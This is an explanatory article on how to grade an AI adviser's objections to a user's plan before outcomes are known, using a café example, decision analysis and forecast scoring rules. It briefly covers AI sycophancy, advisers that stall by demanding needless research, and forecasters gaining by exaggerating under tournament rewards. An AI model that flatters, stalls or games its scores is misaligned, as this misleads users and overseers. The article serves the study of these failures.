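# Scoring whether an AI adviser's objections were correct before outcomes are known

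## What it means for an objection to be correct

People ask AI systems for advice about jobs, money, health and relationships. In a poll of 2,000 British adults released in October 2026 by the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, 21 percent said they use AI chatbots for personal guidance, according to Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users*. Sometimes the system objects to a person's plan. An objection is advice against a plan the person has stated, or a warning that the plan has a serious flaw. Grading an objection means deciding whether the adviser was right to raise it. This is hard to judge from the plan's outcome, because it may be years away or decided by luck, and a person who takes the advice never learns how the plan would have turned out.

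In an invented case, Maya plans to leave a salaried job and put her savings into a café. An AI adviser estimates a 70 percent chance that the café will close within two years and recommends that she keep the job. Compared with keeping the job, success is worth 90,000 dollars to Maya and closure within two years costs her 60,000. These figures cover everything she cares about here, including the pleasure of running her own place, and the example assumes no result in between. The café is the worse choice whenever the chance of closure is above 60 percent, because at 60 percent the 40 percent chance of gaining 90,000 dollars balances the 60 percent chance of losing 60,000. This 60 percent is the threshold probability. The objection was sound if the evidence supports the adviser's 70 percent, but unsound if it supports only 40 percent.

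### Sound objections and bad results

Now suppose Maya opens the café anyway, and two years pass.

| | The café closes | The café survives |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound objection** (the evidence supported 70 percent) | The adviser was right and looks right: 70 cases in 100 | The adviser was right and looks wrong: 30 in 100 |
| **Unsound objection** (the evidence supported 40 percent) | The adviser was wrong and looks right: 40 in 100 | The adviser was wrong and looks wrong: 60 in 100 |

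A grader who judges only by the result will mark down 30 of every 100 sound objections and credit 40 of every 100 unsound ones. The result is some evidence of whether an objection was sound, but not enough to settle it. If the grader starts out thinking an objection is equally likely to be sound or unsound, a closure raises the probability that it was sound from 50 percent to about 64 percent (odds of 7 to 4).

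An unsound objection, or false alarm, is an objection to a plan that was worth pursuing on the evidence available. The adviser makes the opposite error, a missed objection, when it approves a plan or stays silent even though the evidence called for a warning. If the adviser had encouraged Maya despite a 70 percent chance that her café would close, it would have missed an objection, even if the café were thriving two years later.

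The rows of the table are ex ante judgments, which use only information that was available when the adviser gave the advice, and the columns are ex post judgments, which also use what happened afterwards. Decision quality is an ex ante judgment of how well a choice fits the person's options, information and values at the time, whatever the result. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, draws the same distinction, pointing out that a result depends on how the uncertainty resolves, which the decider can't control. He allows outcomes as a direct measure of decision quality only under strong assumptions, for instance that the decider has the right incentives and enough information to learn the real probabilities. Someone who prices thousands of similar insurance policies might come close to meeting these assumptions, but Maya will open only one café.

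Two errors lead graders to judge an objection by the outcome instead of the evidence available when it was made, and experiments have found both in people who know the outcome. Outcome bias is rating a decision better or worse because of its result, even though the decider had the same information either way. Hindsight bias is believing, after learning a result, that it was more predictable than it was. Suppose the evidence supported a 40 percent chance that the café would close, and it closed because the council dug up the street without warning. A grader with outcome bias agrees that 40 percent was the right estimate but still rates the objection highly because the café closed. A grader with hindsight bias no longer accepts the 40 percent estimate and thinks anyone could have foreseen the closure.

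### Late, lucky or never seen

Luck would be a smaller problem if results came quickly and in large numbers, because it would average out. Maya's result takes two years. By then the developer has probably replaced the model that advised her, so the grade comes too late to help anyone decide whether to trust that model while they are using it. Over those two years Maya may also change the menu, take on a partner or fall ill, and each of these makes it harder to judge the original advice by whether her business closed or survived.

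The third obstacle is worse because waiting does not remove it. If Maya heeds the objection, she never opens the café, and nobody will ever observe what it would have earned or lost. That result of the option not taken is called a counterfactual outcome. This may be the common case. In a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had participants discuss a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, about 75 percent reported having followed its advice, as did 64.8 percent of those who had talked about careers. Some of this advice was surely minor, since 59.5 percent of a comparison group that chatted about hobbies also said they had followed advice. But participants also reported following more than 60 percent of the advice that an automated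 grader rated as high-stakes. If people treat objections the same way (the trial did not single them out), most plans that draw an objection never produce a result to check, and the plans that do go ahead belong to people who had some reason to disregard the warning.

Developers also can't tell from their own records whether an objection was correct. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 639,000 conversations with the company's Claude models from March and April 2026. About 6 percent sought personal guidance. Of those, 26 percent concerned work and careers and 11 percent concerned personal finance, so questions like Maya's are ordinary. Because the transcripts end with the chat, the researchers could not tell whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or what people did next. They list how to measure good guidance as an open question.

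An automated classifier measured sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. It checked whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly, and it flagged 9 percent of the guidance conversations. This measure is useful, but it doesn't show whether Claude's objections were correct. An adviser that objected to every proposed café would score very well on willingness to push back, even though many of its objections would be false alarms.

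### The parts of an objection

An objection usually contains several claims, and a grader can check most of them before the outcome is known. Suppose Maya plans to open a café, and the adviser tells her that three other cafés already trade on her street and that her lease would bind her for five years. It then bases a forecast and advice on those facts.

| Part | In Maya's case | What a grader can check it against |
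|---|---|---|
| Factual claims | Three cafés on the street, a five-year lease | The street and the lease, the same day |
| Forecast | 70 percent chance of closure within two years | The evidence available that day; results, over many forecasts |
| Weighing of values | Success is worth 90,000 dollars to her, closure costs her 60,000 | Maya's own account of what she wants |
| Recommendation | Keep the job | Whether it follows from the forecast and the values |

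Marking the parts separately reveals errors that a single grade would hide. Perhaps there is only one other café on the street, and a careful forecaster who knew that would say 65 percent. The adviser then got a fact wrong and a forecast slightly wrong, but its recommendation still stands because 65 percent is above the 60 percent threshold. A single grade of "correct" would hide the factual error, which may matter a great deal to Maya if she is choosing between two streets. An adviser can also have every fact right, forecast 55 percent, and object anyway out of general caution. The objection is then a false alarm, even though only the recommendation is wrong.

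Helzner's proposal is in effect a test of that last step. He measures how closely a decision-maker's choices match the options with the highest expected value, calculated from the decision-maker's own probabilities and values. He assesses this separately from whether those probabilities are good and how things turned out, so the test needs neither an answer key nor a known outcome. The usual alternative is a key of expert-approved choices, but Helzner found he could not credibly build one for his insurance-claims experiment, because expert judgment varies and the key would depend on which experts he asked. An adviser that told Maya 70 percent, accepted her figures and then recommended the café would fail his test, but one that made up the 70 percent and reasoned correctly from it would pass. Consistency is therefore only one part of a correct objection, and the facts and the forecast need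 separate checks.

### Whose information counts

"The evidence supported 70 percent" doesn't specify whose evidence. Suppose Maya has a signed agreement to supply lunches to the hospital across the road, which lowers the chance of closure to 45 percent, but she did not mention it and the adviser did not ask. The objection was sound given the information the adviser had, but a false alarm given what Maya knew.

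Counting only the adviser's information lets an adviser protect itself by never asking questions, while counting everything Maya knew makes it responsible for facts she would have withheld however it asked. A better standard counts what the adviser knew plus whatever a reasonable question would have revealed. The adviser gets no credit for its objection under this standard, because the reasonable question "Do you have any customers lined up?" would have revealed the hospital. If the council had been secretly planning to dig up the street, no question to Maya would have revealed it, so the plan should not count for or against anyone.

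Medicine calls this kind of failure a contextual error, which *A qualitative evaluation of the crucial attributes of contextual Information* defines as a mistaken decision that comes from inattention to the patient's circumstances. For example, a clinician might review a patient's diabetes because their glucose keeps rising, but not discover that the person who looks after them has fallen ill. *Effect of Electronic Health Record Clinical Decision Support on Contextualization of Care*, a randomised trial, describes a woman who made three needless visits to the emergency department because she had missed her dialysis. Nobody asked her why she had missed it, and the reason turned out to be easy to fix. In the trial, software that drew physicians' attention to such circumstances made them more likely to act on them. Patients whose care plans addressed their circumstances tended to have better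 results, but the software did not improve patients' results overall. There is therefore good reason to ask about a patient's circumstances, though the evidence that asking improves results is incomplete.

There is direct evidence that the grade given to AI advice depends on what information the grader has. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) collected answers to health and finance questions from three leading models of the time and used an LLM grader, a large language model instructed to grade text against stated criteria, to rate their safety from 1 to 7. The grader rated each answer twice, once with no information about the user and once with a profile of 14 facts such as income and debt. For highly vulnerable users, identical answers scored 5 ("safe") without the profile and 3 ("somewhat unsafe") with it. When the researchers added up to five of these facts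 to the user's question, so that the advising model also had them, scores for these users rose to almost 4, leaving a gap of about a point. The researchers did not check their grader against human experts, so the exact sizes of these differences deserve little trust, but the direction was the same across all three models and both subjects.

Users also differ in how well they can describe their situation. Economists at MIT and Stanford fed questions written by 1,000 people into two AI models and simulated what would happen to someone who followed the answers for life. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026) reports that answers to people with low financial literacy led to nearly $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than answers to people with high literacy, with income and investment returns held equal. A grader who counts only what the user typed would find no fault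 in either set of answers, and would be most lenient with the adviser when users most needed it to ask for more information.

"Reasonable" is open to interpretation, and users don't want to answer a long list of questions before hearing what an adviser thinks of a café. One workable rule is to count a question as reasonable if its answer could plausibly have moved the forecast across the threshold. This rule would include a question about customers and exclude one about Maya's own taste in coffee.

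### Whose values count

The objection should be judged by Maya's values, because she will live with the result and no fact about the street or the trade could show that 90,000 dollars is the wrong value for her own success. Suppose the adviser is more cautious than she is and treats closure as a loss of 120,000 dollars. Its threshold for objecting drops from a 60 percent chance of closure to about 43 percent, so it will object to a café with a 50 percent chance of closure, which is worth opening by Maya's values. That objection is a false alarm even if every fact and forecast in it is accurate.

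Advisers can introduce values without saying so. In the MIT simulations, the model recommended putting less money into shares when an otherwise identical question included "I am a woman" rather than "I am a man". The researchers note that this might be a reasonable guess about preferences, which the AI could at least make explicit, or a bias picked up from training data. Either way, the model assumed an attitude to risk that the user had not expressed. The adviser should ask the user about it, just as it should ask for missing facts.

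Facts and values can be hard to tell apart in what people say. *On paper it was a surgical success*, an interview study of medical specialists in the Netherlands, found that distinguishing a patient's circumstances from the patient's preferences was one of the main difficulties. Maya might tell the adviser that she "can't stay in that office", and a grader has to know what she means before marking anything. If she means that her employer is about to close it, she is making a factual claim that the adviser should check, and the job she is comparing the café with may not exist. If she means that she hates the place, she is expressing a value that her 90,000 and 60,000 already reflect.

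People misjudge what they want, so the adviser can still question Maya's first answer and fairly ask whether she has thought about the evenings and weekends. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) tentatively proposes that an AI adviser ask clarifying questions, disagree openly and briefly, and then treat the decision as the user's. Its rule of thumb is to challenge the way someone has framed a decision if they would thank you for it, now or in hindsight. Asking whether Maya would be thankful now is fine, but whether she would be thankful in hindsight depends on the outcome. She is much more likely to be grateful for a warning if the café closes than if it flourishes, even though the warning was equally good or bad in both cases.

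Under an ex ante standard, the adviser's objection was therefore correct if a competent forecaster would have put the chance of closure above the 60 percent that Maya's own figures imply. This forecaster would know only what the adviser knew that day and what it could have learned by asking a reasonable question.

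## Checking an objection with decision analysis

Decision analysis is a method for choosing under uncertainty. The analyst lists the options, estimates how likely each result is under each option, puts a value on every result, and picks the option with the highest average value. Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford University, named the field in the 1960s. The method suits grading objections because someone could estimate all of its inputs on the day of the advice, so a grader can apply it without waiting to see what happens to Maya's café.

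A correct calculation doesn't help if it answers the wrong question or leaves out the best option. Howard's colleague Carl Spetzler, with Winter and Meyer, therefore proposes a broader checklist in *Decision Quality* (2016). It divides every decision into six elements: the frame (what the person takes the decision to be about), the alternatives, the information, the values, the reasoning and the commitment to act. They designed it for judging a decision before anyone acts on it. An objection can concern any of the six elements, and a grader needs a different check for each.

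| Element | An objection to Maya's plan | How a grader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | "You want to get out of your office, and a café is only one way to do that." | Ask Maya whether this wider question is really hers |
| Alternatives | "You could run a weekend stall first and keep the job." | Find out whether a stall is feasible, then compare its value with the café's and the job's |
| Information | "Three cafés already trade on that street." | Walk down the street |
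| Values | "You said evenings with your children come first, and a café will take most of them." | Reread what Maya said, and ask her if it is unclear |
| Reasoning | "Even on your own figures, the café loses money on average." | Redo the calculation |
| Commitment | "Your sister is supposed to run the kitchen, and she hasn't agreed." | Ask the sister |

Objections to the frame are the hardest to grade, because no document or calculation settles what Maya is really deciding. They can also matter most. *Closing the Decision Quality Gap* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2024) lists solving the wrong problem first among the reasons smart people decide badly. If Maya mainly wants to get away from her manager, the obvious alternative to the café is a different office job, and checking the café's accounts, however carefully, would not reveal that option.

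Strategic Decisions Group's *Requirements of Decision Quality* (2016), a handout from Spetzler's consulting firm, compares the six elements to a chain and says a decision is no better than its weakest link. An objection can therefore be sound even if it finds only one flaw in an otherwise excellent plan. But if any flaw counts, the rule accepts too many objections. Maya has not interviewed every café owner in the city, so her information is incomplete, but an adviser that objected on those grounds would be wasting her time. Strategic Decisions Group's *Slider Scale for Decision Quality* (2016) sensibly addresses this by rating each element from 0 to 100 percent and setting 100 percent at the point where further improvement is no longer worthwhile. It gives no formula for finding that point, though, and two careful graders could easily rate the same plan at 50 and 80 percent. For a flaw in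 the information, the values or the reasoning, a grader can apply a firmer test by calculating whether correcting the flaw would change what Maya should do.

### Working out the threshold

Call the chance that the café closes within two years *p*. Compared with keeping the job, opening it is worth on average

90,000 × (1 − *p*) − 60,000 × *p* = 90,000 − 150,000 × *p* dollars.

The average result is zero at Maya's threshold, a 60 percent chance of closure. For any plan with one good and one bad result, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. If the evidence supports a 70 percent chance of closure, the café loses 15,000 dollars on average and the objection is correct. At 50 percent, it gains 15,000 dollars on average and the objection is wrong. Each percentage point added to the chance of closure lowers the average result by 1,500 dollars.

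The threshold depends on what the adviser recommends instead. Suppose a weekend stall would be worth 20,000 dollars more to Maya than keeping her job. At a 50 percent chance of closure, the café is worth 15,000 dollars more than the job but 5,000 less than the stall. "Keep the job and forget the café" is therefore bad advice and "start with a stall" is good advice, although both object to the same plan and rest on the same forecast. A grader who records only that the adviser objected can't distinguish between them.

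The verdict also depends on Maya's values, and some verdicts are much less sensitive to them than others. The table keeps the forecast at 70 percent and varies the payoffs.

| Gain if the café survives | Loss if it closes | Threshold | Average value of opening at 70 percent | The objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 60,000 | 60% | −15,000 | Stands |
| 90,000 | 90,000 | 50% | −36,000 | Stands |
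| 120,000 | 60,000 | 67% | −6,000 | Stands, narrowly |
| 150,000 | 60,000 | 71% | +3,000 | Fails |
| 90,000 | 30,000 | 75% | +6,000 | Fails |

If the forecast chance of closure is 70 percent, the objection fails only if Maya's figures change a lot. Success would have to be worth more than 140,000 dollars to her, or closure would have to cost her less than about 38,600. At 62 percent the objection still stands on her original figures, but it fails if success is worth more than about 97,900 dollars to her, which is only about 8,000 more than her original figure. Nobody knows what running their own café is worth to them that precisely, so a verdict at 62 percent is fragile. A wrong verdict would also matter little, because opening the café at 62 percent loses Maya only 3,000 dollars on average.

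Before doing any of this, a grader should check that the figures are valuations, not just cash. Maya's figures already allow for how much she minds the risk. Most people who talk to an AI will give cash amounts instead, and people usually mind losing their savings more than they would enjoy gaining the same amount. Decision analysts handle this with a utility function, a curve that converts money into how much it matters to the person. If Maya's figures were cash, and she had an exponential utility function with a risk tolerance of 100,000 dollars (a common way of describing moderate caution), her threshold would drop from 60 percent to about 42 percent, and an objection at 50 percent would be sound.

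### "Find out the footfall first"

Some objections are about a plan's timing. An adviser might tell Maya to count the people walking past the premises before she signs the lease. This advice can be right even when "don't open a café" is wrong.

When the chance of closure is 50 percent, opening is worth 15,000 dollars on average. Suppose the street is equally likely to turn out busy or quiet, and the chance of closure is 30 percent on a busy street and 70 percent on a quiet one. If Maya counts first and finds the street busy, she opens, which is worth 45,000 dollars on average. If she finds it quiet, she keeps the job, which is worth zero on this scale. Counting first is therefore worth 22,500 dollars on average, before subtracting what the count costs. This is 7,500 dollars more than opening without a count, and the difference is called the value of information. The advice to wait is correct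 if a count costs her less than that. If the count is free but someone else might take the premises in the meantime, she should still wait unless the chance of that is above one in three.

Suppose footfall matters less, and the chance of closure is 45 percent on a busy street and 55 percent on a quiet one. Both are below the threshold, so Maya should open regardless of what the count shows, and the count has no value. A grader can therefore test the common advice to "do more research" by checking whether the adviser can name a finding that would change the plan. An adviser that can't is stalling, however prudent it sounds. The earlier rule about which questions an adviser should have asked Maya follows the same logic, since asking takes almost no effort.

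An adviser may object correctly and still miss a better option. Suppose the forecast is 70 percent, made up of 50 percent on a busy street and 90 percent on a quiet one. The adviser is right that Maya should not sign today. But a count has an even chance of showing that the street is busy, in which case opening is worth 15,000 dollars, so counting first is again worth 7,500 dollars more than keeping the job without counting. If the adviser says only "keep the job", its advice is second best because it leaves out the count.

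No research can be worth more to Maya than knowing for certain whether the café would survive. That knowledge would be worth 27,000 dollars at a forecast of 70 percent and 30,000 at 50 percent. Its value peaks at 36,000 dollars at the threshold, where she has the least reason to prefer either choice. An adviser should therefore be most inclined to suggest further research when the forecast is close to the threshold, provided there is something cheap to find out.

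### Advice that stops people looking

An objection also affects what people investigate afterwards. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse a person who hears an AI's advice, decides how much further to investigate, and then acts. They measure decision quality by the average payoff of the final action, without subtracting the resources spent on investigating. They prove that accurate advice can lower this average payoff.

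The paper's simplest example is a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 unit if the case is mild (a 30 percent chance), −3 if treatment would do harm (60 percent), and 3 if the case is severe (10 percent). Not treating is worth zero. Without AI, the doctor finds it worthwhile to run some tests, and the resulting decisions are worth 0.364 on average. Now suppose an AI identifies all the severe cases without error, and the doctor treats those patients. Treatment would harm two in three of the remaining patients, and tests to pick out the mild cases are no longer worthwhile, so the doctor neither tests nor treats them. The decisions are now worth 0.300 on average, about 17.6 percent less than without the AI.

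The doctor's choice is reasonable because, after subtracting the tests' average cost of 0.244, the doctor is better off with the AI (0.300 against 0.120). The patient is worse off, having lost the benefit of tests whose cost fell on the doctor. Maya does her own research and lives with the result, so this kind of loss might not trouble her. But Chen and colleagues also construct a case, using a different formula for the cost of information, in which the person is worse off even after counting the effort saved.

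Making the advice more informative doesn't steadily fix the problem either. Whenever a harmful signal of this kind exists, Chen and colleagues show how to build a series of increasingly informative signals along which decision quality first falls and then rises. It falls because the advice can be good enough that the decision maker stops investigating, but not good enough to make up for what the investigation would have revealed. It eventually rises because an adviser that reveals everything leaves nothing to investigate.

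They also prove that none of this can happen when there are only two possible states of the world. If the only possibilities are that Maya's café closes or survives, an AI's advice cannot make her final choice worse on average, provided she understands how reliable the advice is. This guarantee no longer holds if a fuller description of the problem has three possibilities: a café would do well on either side of the road, only on the hospital side, or nowhere in the area. A true warning that her street is crowded could then lead Maya to drop the whole idea without looking across the road. Whether it would do so depends on the numbers, but a grader who considered only "closes" and "survives" could not check for this.

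Chen and colleagues recommend that anyone auditing AI advice record people's follow-up checks as well as their final choices. Someone grading an objection on the day it was made can't record these yet, but can check whether the adviser gave Maya a reason to keep looking by telling her which fact would overturn its objection.

### Simulating the results of financial advice

Maya's problem can be worked out by hand. Decisions about saving and investing unfold over decades, and their results depend on pay, job losses and markets, so working out the average result takes a computer simulation. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues built the MIT and Stanford simulation mentioned earlier to do this for the advice that AI models give (*AI Financial Advice*, 2026).

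The researchers asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to an AI and ask for advice on spending and investing, and kept the 952 sets of responses that passed their quality checks. They then simulated 1,000 lives, each starting work at 22 with no savings and running up to age 89. For each year of a life, the program draws a request written by a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, replaces the figures with the simulated person's own, and sends it to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A smaller model converts the written answer into dollar amounts for spending, saving and each type of investment. The program then draws that year's pay, employment and market returns at random.

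The researchers compared the results with what respondents said they did with their money, and with the best choices according to a standard economic model of lifetime saving. The simulated people in that model had exactly the same luck as those who followed the AI, so the AI couldn't look good merely because its clients lived through a boom.

GPT-5.2 did well on the broad questions. More than 20 percent of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but in the simulation nearly everyone who followed the AI's advice had more than that by age 30. A third of respondents owned no shares, while almost everyone in the simulation owned some, mostly through diversified funds, and kept a smaller proportion of their money in shares after about age 45, as the theory recommends.

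GPT-5.2 did worse on the finer points. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2 advised them to cut their spending by a similar proportion even though they had savings to draw on. In the economic model, their spending barely fell. If a newly unemployed person with ample savings planned to keep spending as usual and the AI objected, the objection would be a false alarm by this benchmark. In retirement, more than 98 percent of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4 percent of the person's assets, a popular rule of thumb, whereas almost nobody in the economic model withdrew that little. GPT-5.2 also tended to let investments drift with the market instead of rebalancing them. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had much the same strengths and faults.

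To summarize how thrifty the advice was, the researchers calculated what preferences a person would need for it to be ideal. These included a discount factor of 1.034, which is the weight someone gives to next year's wellbeing relative to this year's. It is normally a little below 1, and a value above 1 means the person cares more about each coming year than about the present one. The researchers then replaced the respondents' requests with a detailed one of their own, which listed the person's full circumstances and told the AI to plan over a whole lifetime. The discount factor fell to 0.99, and the spending cuts after job loss became smaller.

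Choukhmane and colleagues point out that an adviser might reasonably set a high savings target to allow for people falling short of it, so the ordinary advice isn't necessarily too cautious. Another explanation they consider is that people want to leave money to heirs, but respondents rarely mentioned this. In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, De Silva suggests a more mundane cause: much of the models' training text describes how most people don't save enough. The advice makes people save too much if they follow it exactly, as the simulation assumes, but it might be about right if they save half of what the AI recommends. The simulation therefore can't show whether the advice is too cautious for real users.

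The researchers note that an economic model's exact recommendations depend on how it is specified and on the preferences assumed, and they base their favourable verdict on principles that hold across the standard versions, such as building a buffer of savings. A grader could do the same with objections. Nearly any version of the model would support "You have no emergency savings", but support for "you should save 20 percent and not 15" depends on which version the grader picked. In *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Vereckey quotes Choukhmane as saying that clear benchmarks do not yet exist, particularly for how advice should vary between groups.

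The AI's answers also varied when Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same request five times for each respondent. The typical spread (median standard deviation) was 3,220 dollars in recommended annual spending and 6.5 percentage points in the recommended share of wealth to hold in equities. Most of this variation came from the advice itself, not from converting it into numbers. An adviser whose forecasts for Maya's café varied by six or seven points could object in one conversation and approve in another. A grader who wants to assess the adviser, and not just one reply, should therefore ask the same question several times.

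### Measuring whether choices fit together

The financial simulation needs a detailed model of the economy. Helzner's test of whether choices follow from the decision-maker's own probabilities and values needs no such model, because it looks only at patterns in the choices. Helzner measures consistency with a number called alpha. If a decision-maker has two options, the odds of choosing the better one are

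exp(alpha × the difference in expected value),

where the worst possible result counts as 0 and the best as 1. At an alpha of zero the decision-maker picks at random. As alpha grows, the choice of the better option approaches certainty.

On this scale, closure is worth 0 to Maya, success is worth 1, and keeping the job is worth 0.4, because the job is 60,000 dollars better than closure and success is 150,000 dollars better. With a 70 percent chance of closure, the café is worth 0.3, so the job is better by 0.1. An adviser with an alpha of 10 would recommend the job 73 percent of the time, and one with an alpha of 50 more than 99 percent of the time. Under this measure, a mistake therefore counts for more when one option is clearly better, whereas a simple count would weight all mistakes equally.

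Helzner tried it on two models from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They chose which insurance claims to investigate and which gambles to take, making about 300 choices at each of five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Higher temperatures should make choices less consistent, and GPT-4o became less consistent on both tasks. Its alpha on the gambles fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. Claude's results showed no clear trend, but this is weak evidence that temperature didn't affect its consistency, because the insurance experiment could not reliably have detected an effect even as large as GPT-4o's. Helzner also warns against ranking the models by alpha, because it depends on the task and on the statistical model used to calculate it.

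The measure takes hundreds of choices to estimate, so it describes an adviser overall and can't grade the one objection that Maya received. It also can't separate what an adviser believes from what it values, as Helzner demonstrates. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of closure at 70 percent and accepts Maya's figures, while another puts it at 50 percent but, like the over-cautious adviser described earlier, treats closure as a loss of 120,000 dollars. Both calculate that the café is worth −15,000 dollars, and both tell her to keep the job. If the second adviser's forecast is right, its objection is a false alarm, but its recommendation doesn't reveal this. Helzner notes that a decision-maker who dislikes unknown odds can also score as highly consistent, because the statistical model can treat the dislike as a pessimistic belief, so an AI that is pessimistic about everything unfamiliar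 might still get a very good alpha.

If the adviser has to state its forecast and the values it used, a grader can check a single objection by redoing one calculation, and can see which of the two numbers is wrong.

### Good reasoning from bad numbers

Stated numbers can still be wrong. Suppose the adviser reasons correctly from a 70 percent forecast, but the evidence supports only 40 percent. Opening the café was then worth 30,000 dollars on average, and heeding the objection costs Maya that amount. Helzner's test does not catch this kind of error, which is probably the more dangerous kind because a well-argued objection is easier to believe.

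The grader therefore needs a probability that doesn't come from the adviser. The grader would naturally start with records of how similar cafés have fared, and can ask a panel of experts for an estimate where there are few records. Scoring rules can show over many cases whether the adviser's own forecasts are reliable. All of these methods leave some doubt about the probability, so a sceptic could fairly say that decision analysis has replaced an argument about whether the objection was right with an argument about whether the chance of closure was 55 or 65 percent.

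That is still progress, because people can look for evidence about a number, and many verdicts don't depend on its exact value. Suppose Maya can say only that success is worth between 80,000 and 100,000 dollars to her and that closure would cost between 50,000 and 70,000. Her threshold then lies between 53 and 67 percent. Whichever figures in those ranges are right, an objection is sound if the chance of closure, given the evidence, is above 67 percent, and a false alarm if it is below 53. Between those points, reasonable graders can disagree, and "undetermined" is a more accurate grade than "correct" or "incorrect".

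Maya can use her best single estimate of each figure instead of the ranges because, unless her uncertainties are linked, the average value of opening depends only on those estimates. The ranges matter to a grader who wants a verdict that other graders would share. By that standard, even the original objection is less secure than it looked. Its 70 percent is only three points above the top of the range, so a grader who thinks the evidence might equally support 65 percent cannot yet call it correct.

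## Scoring the forecasts inside an objection

A grader can judge an adviser's 70 percent forecasts by looking at the outcomes for many cafés, but not from one café alone. If the adviser gives each of a thousand cafés a 70 percent chance of closing and only 450 close, its forecasts are too gloomy, and the grader has good reason to distrust its next objection even before the outcome is known.

### Making "this will probably fail" checkable

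An objection like "this will probably fail" can't be scored because it has no date, "fail" might mean closing or just earning less than Maya hoped, and "probably" could mean anything from 51 to 99 percent. Forecasting researchers avoid these problems by writing each question as a yes-or-no statement and specifying which source will settle it. One question in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), dated July 1, 2026, is whether the first estimate of UK growth for the second quarter will exceed the 0.6 percent first published for the first quarter. The answer comes from the Office for National Statistics' August 13 release.

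An adviser could do the same for Maya on the day it objects.

| Statement | Date | Source of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the third month are below 15,000 dollars | Three months after opening | Till records | 60% |
| Maya has put in more money than she planned | One year after opening | Bank statements | 65% |
| The café has closed | Two years after opening | The premises | 70% |

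The sales forecast can be scored 21 months before the closure forecast. To make the early score useful, the adviser should also state how the chance of closure depends on sales. Suppose it puts that chance at 90 percent if sales are poor and 40 percent if they aren't. Weighted by the 60 percent chance of poor sales, these average 70 percent, which matches its overall forecast of closure. An adviser that gave 80 and 30 percent instead would be contradicting itself, because those average 60. A grader can check this before either outcome is known.

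If her sales turn out well, the chance of closure drops to 40 percent and she should carry on, although the objection was still sound. By comparing forecasts with actual sales at many cafés, a grader could find out within a few months whether the adviser's sales forecasts are accurate. To check whether poor sales lead to closure nine times in ten, the grader would have to look at older cafés that have already closed or survived.

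The adviser must record all of this when it gives the advice. Once the result is known, people can reinterpret "probably" to fit it, and hindsight bias makes the new reading feel honest. Forecasters also report probabilities that differ from what they believe when they can see how they are doing. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes a football forecasting tournament in his mathematics department at York. With a few games left, he tried to protect his lead by submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. He proposes collecting every forecast in advance.

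Selective reporting is harder to prevent. A company that holds a thousand old forecasts can publish the best hundred. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a public contest for AI forecasters that guards against this. Each AI combines its forecasts with a secret number, turns the result into a short code, and posts the code on a public blockchain before the deadline. Afterwards it reveals the forecasts and the secret number, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the forecasts haven't changed. The same method would suit private advice, because the code reveals nothing about Maya.

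### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Most forecast scoring uses one of two formulas. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. If an adviser gives a 70 percent chance that the café will close and it does, the Brier score is 0.09 and the logarithmic score is 0.36. If the café survives, the scores are 0.49 and 1.20.

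Both are proper scoring rules. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, define a rule as proper if a forecaster who states its true belief expects a penalty at least as low as it would get by stating anything else, and as strictly proper if every other statement is worse. The proof for the Brier score takes one line. Say the adviser believes the chance of closure is *p* and states *q*. Its expected score is

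*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The adviser can't change the last term, which depends only on *p*. The squared term is zero when *q* equals *p* and positive otherwise, so the adviser does best by stating what it believes. The table shows the expected scores when the true chance is 70 percent.

| Stated chance of closure | Expected Brier score | Expected logarithmic score |
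|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

If an adviser believes the risk is 70 percent but says 90 percent to get Maya's attention, its expected Brier score worsens from 0.21 to 0.25. Understating the risk as 50 percent would worsen the score by the same amount.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. If an adviser says 100 percent and is wrong once, its average logarithmic score is permanently infinitely bad, whereas its Brier penalty for that forecast is only 1. MacKay compares the infinite penalty to a gambler who stakes everything on the wrong result. His department later switched to logarithmic scores, and some players who went all in at the end of a tournament finished with a score of minus infinity. For an adviser's general record, the Brier score is more forgiving of a single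 slip and easier to break into components. But someone who hears "this is certain to work" may well stake everything on it, so a grader should look at the logarithmic score too.

Neither formula keeps forecasters honest under every reward scheme. MacKay notes that a bonus has to be proportional to the score. A prize for coming first, or for passing a set mark, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate and hope for luck. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) simulated a tournament of ten yes-or-no questions. The forecasters who exaggerated most cleverly did best, lucky unskilled ones came next, and honest, highly skilled ones came last of the four groups. A developer that tests several models on a few dozen plans and releases the top scorer is running a tournament of this kind.

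### Calibration and discrimination

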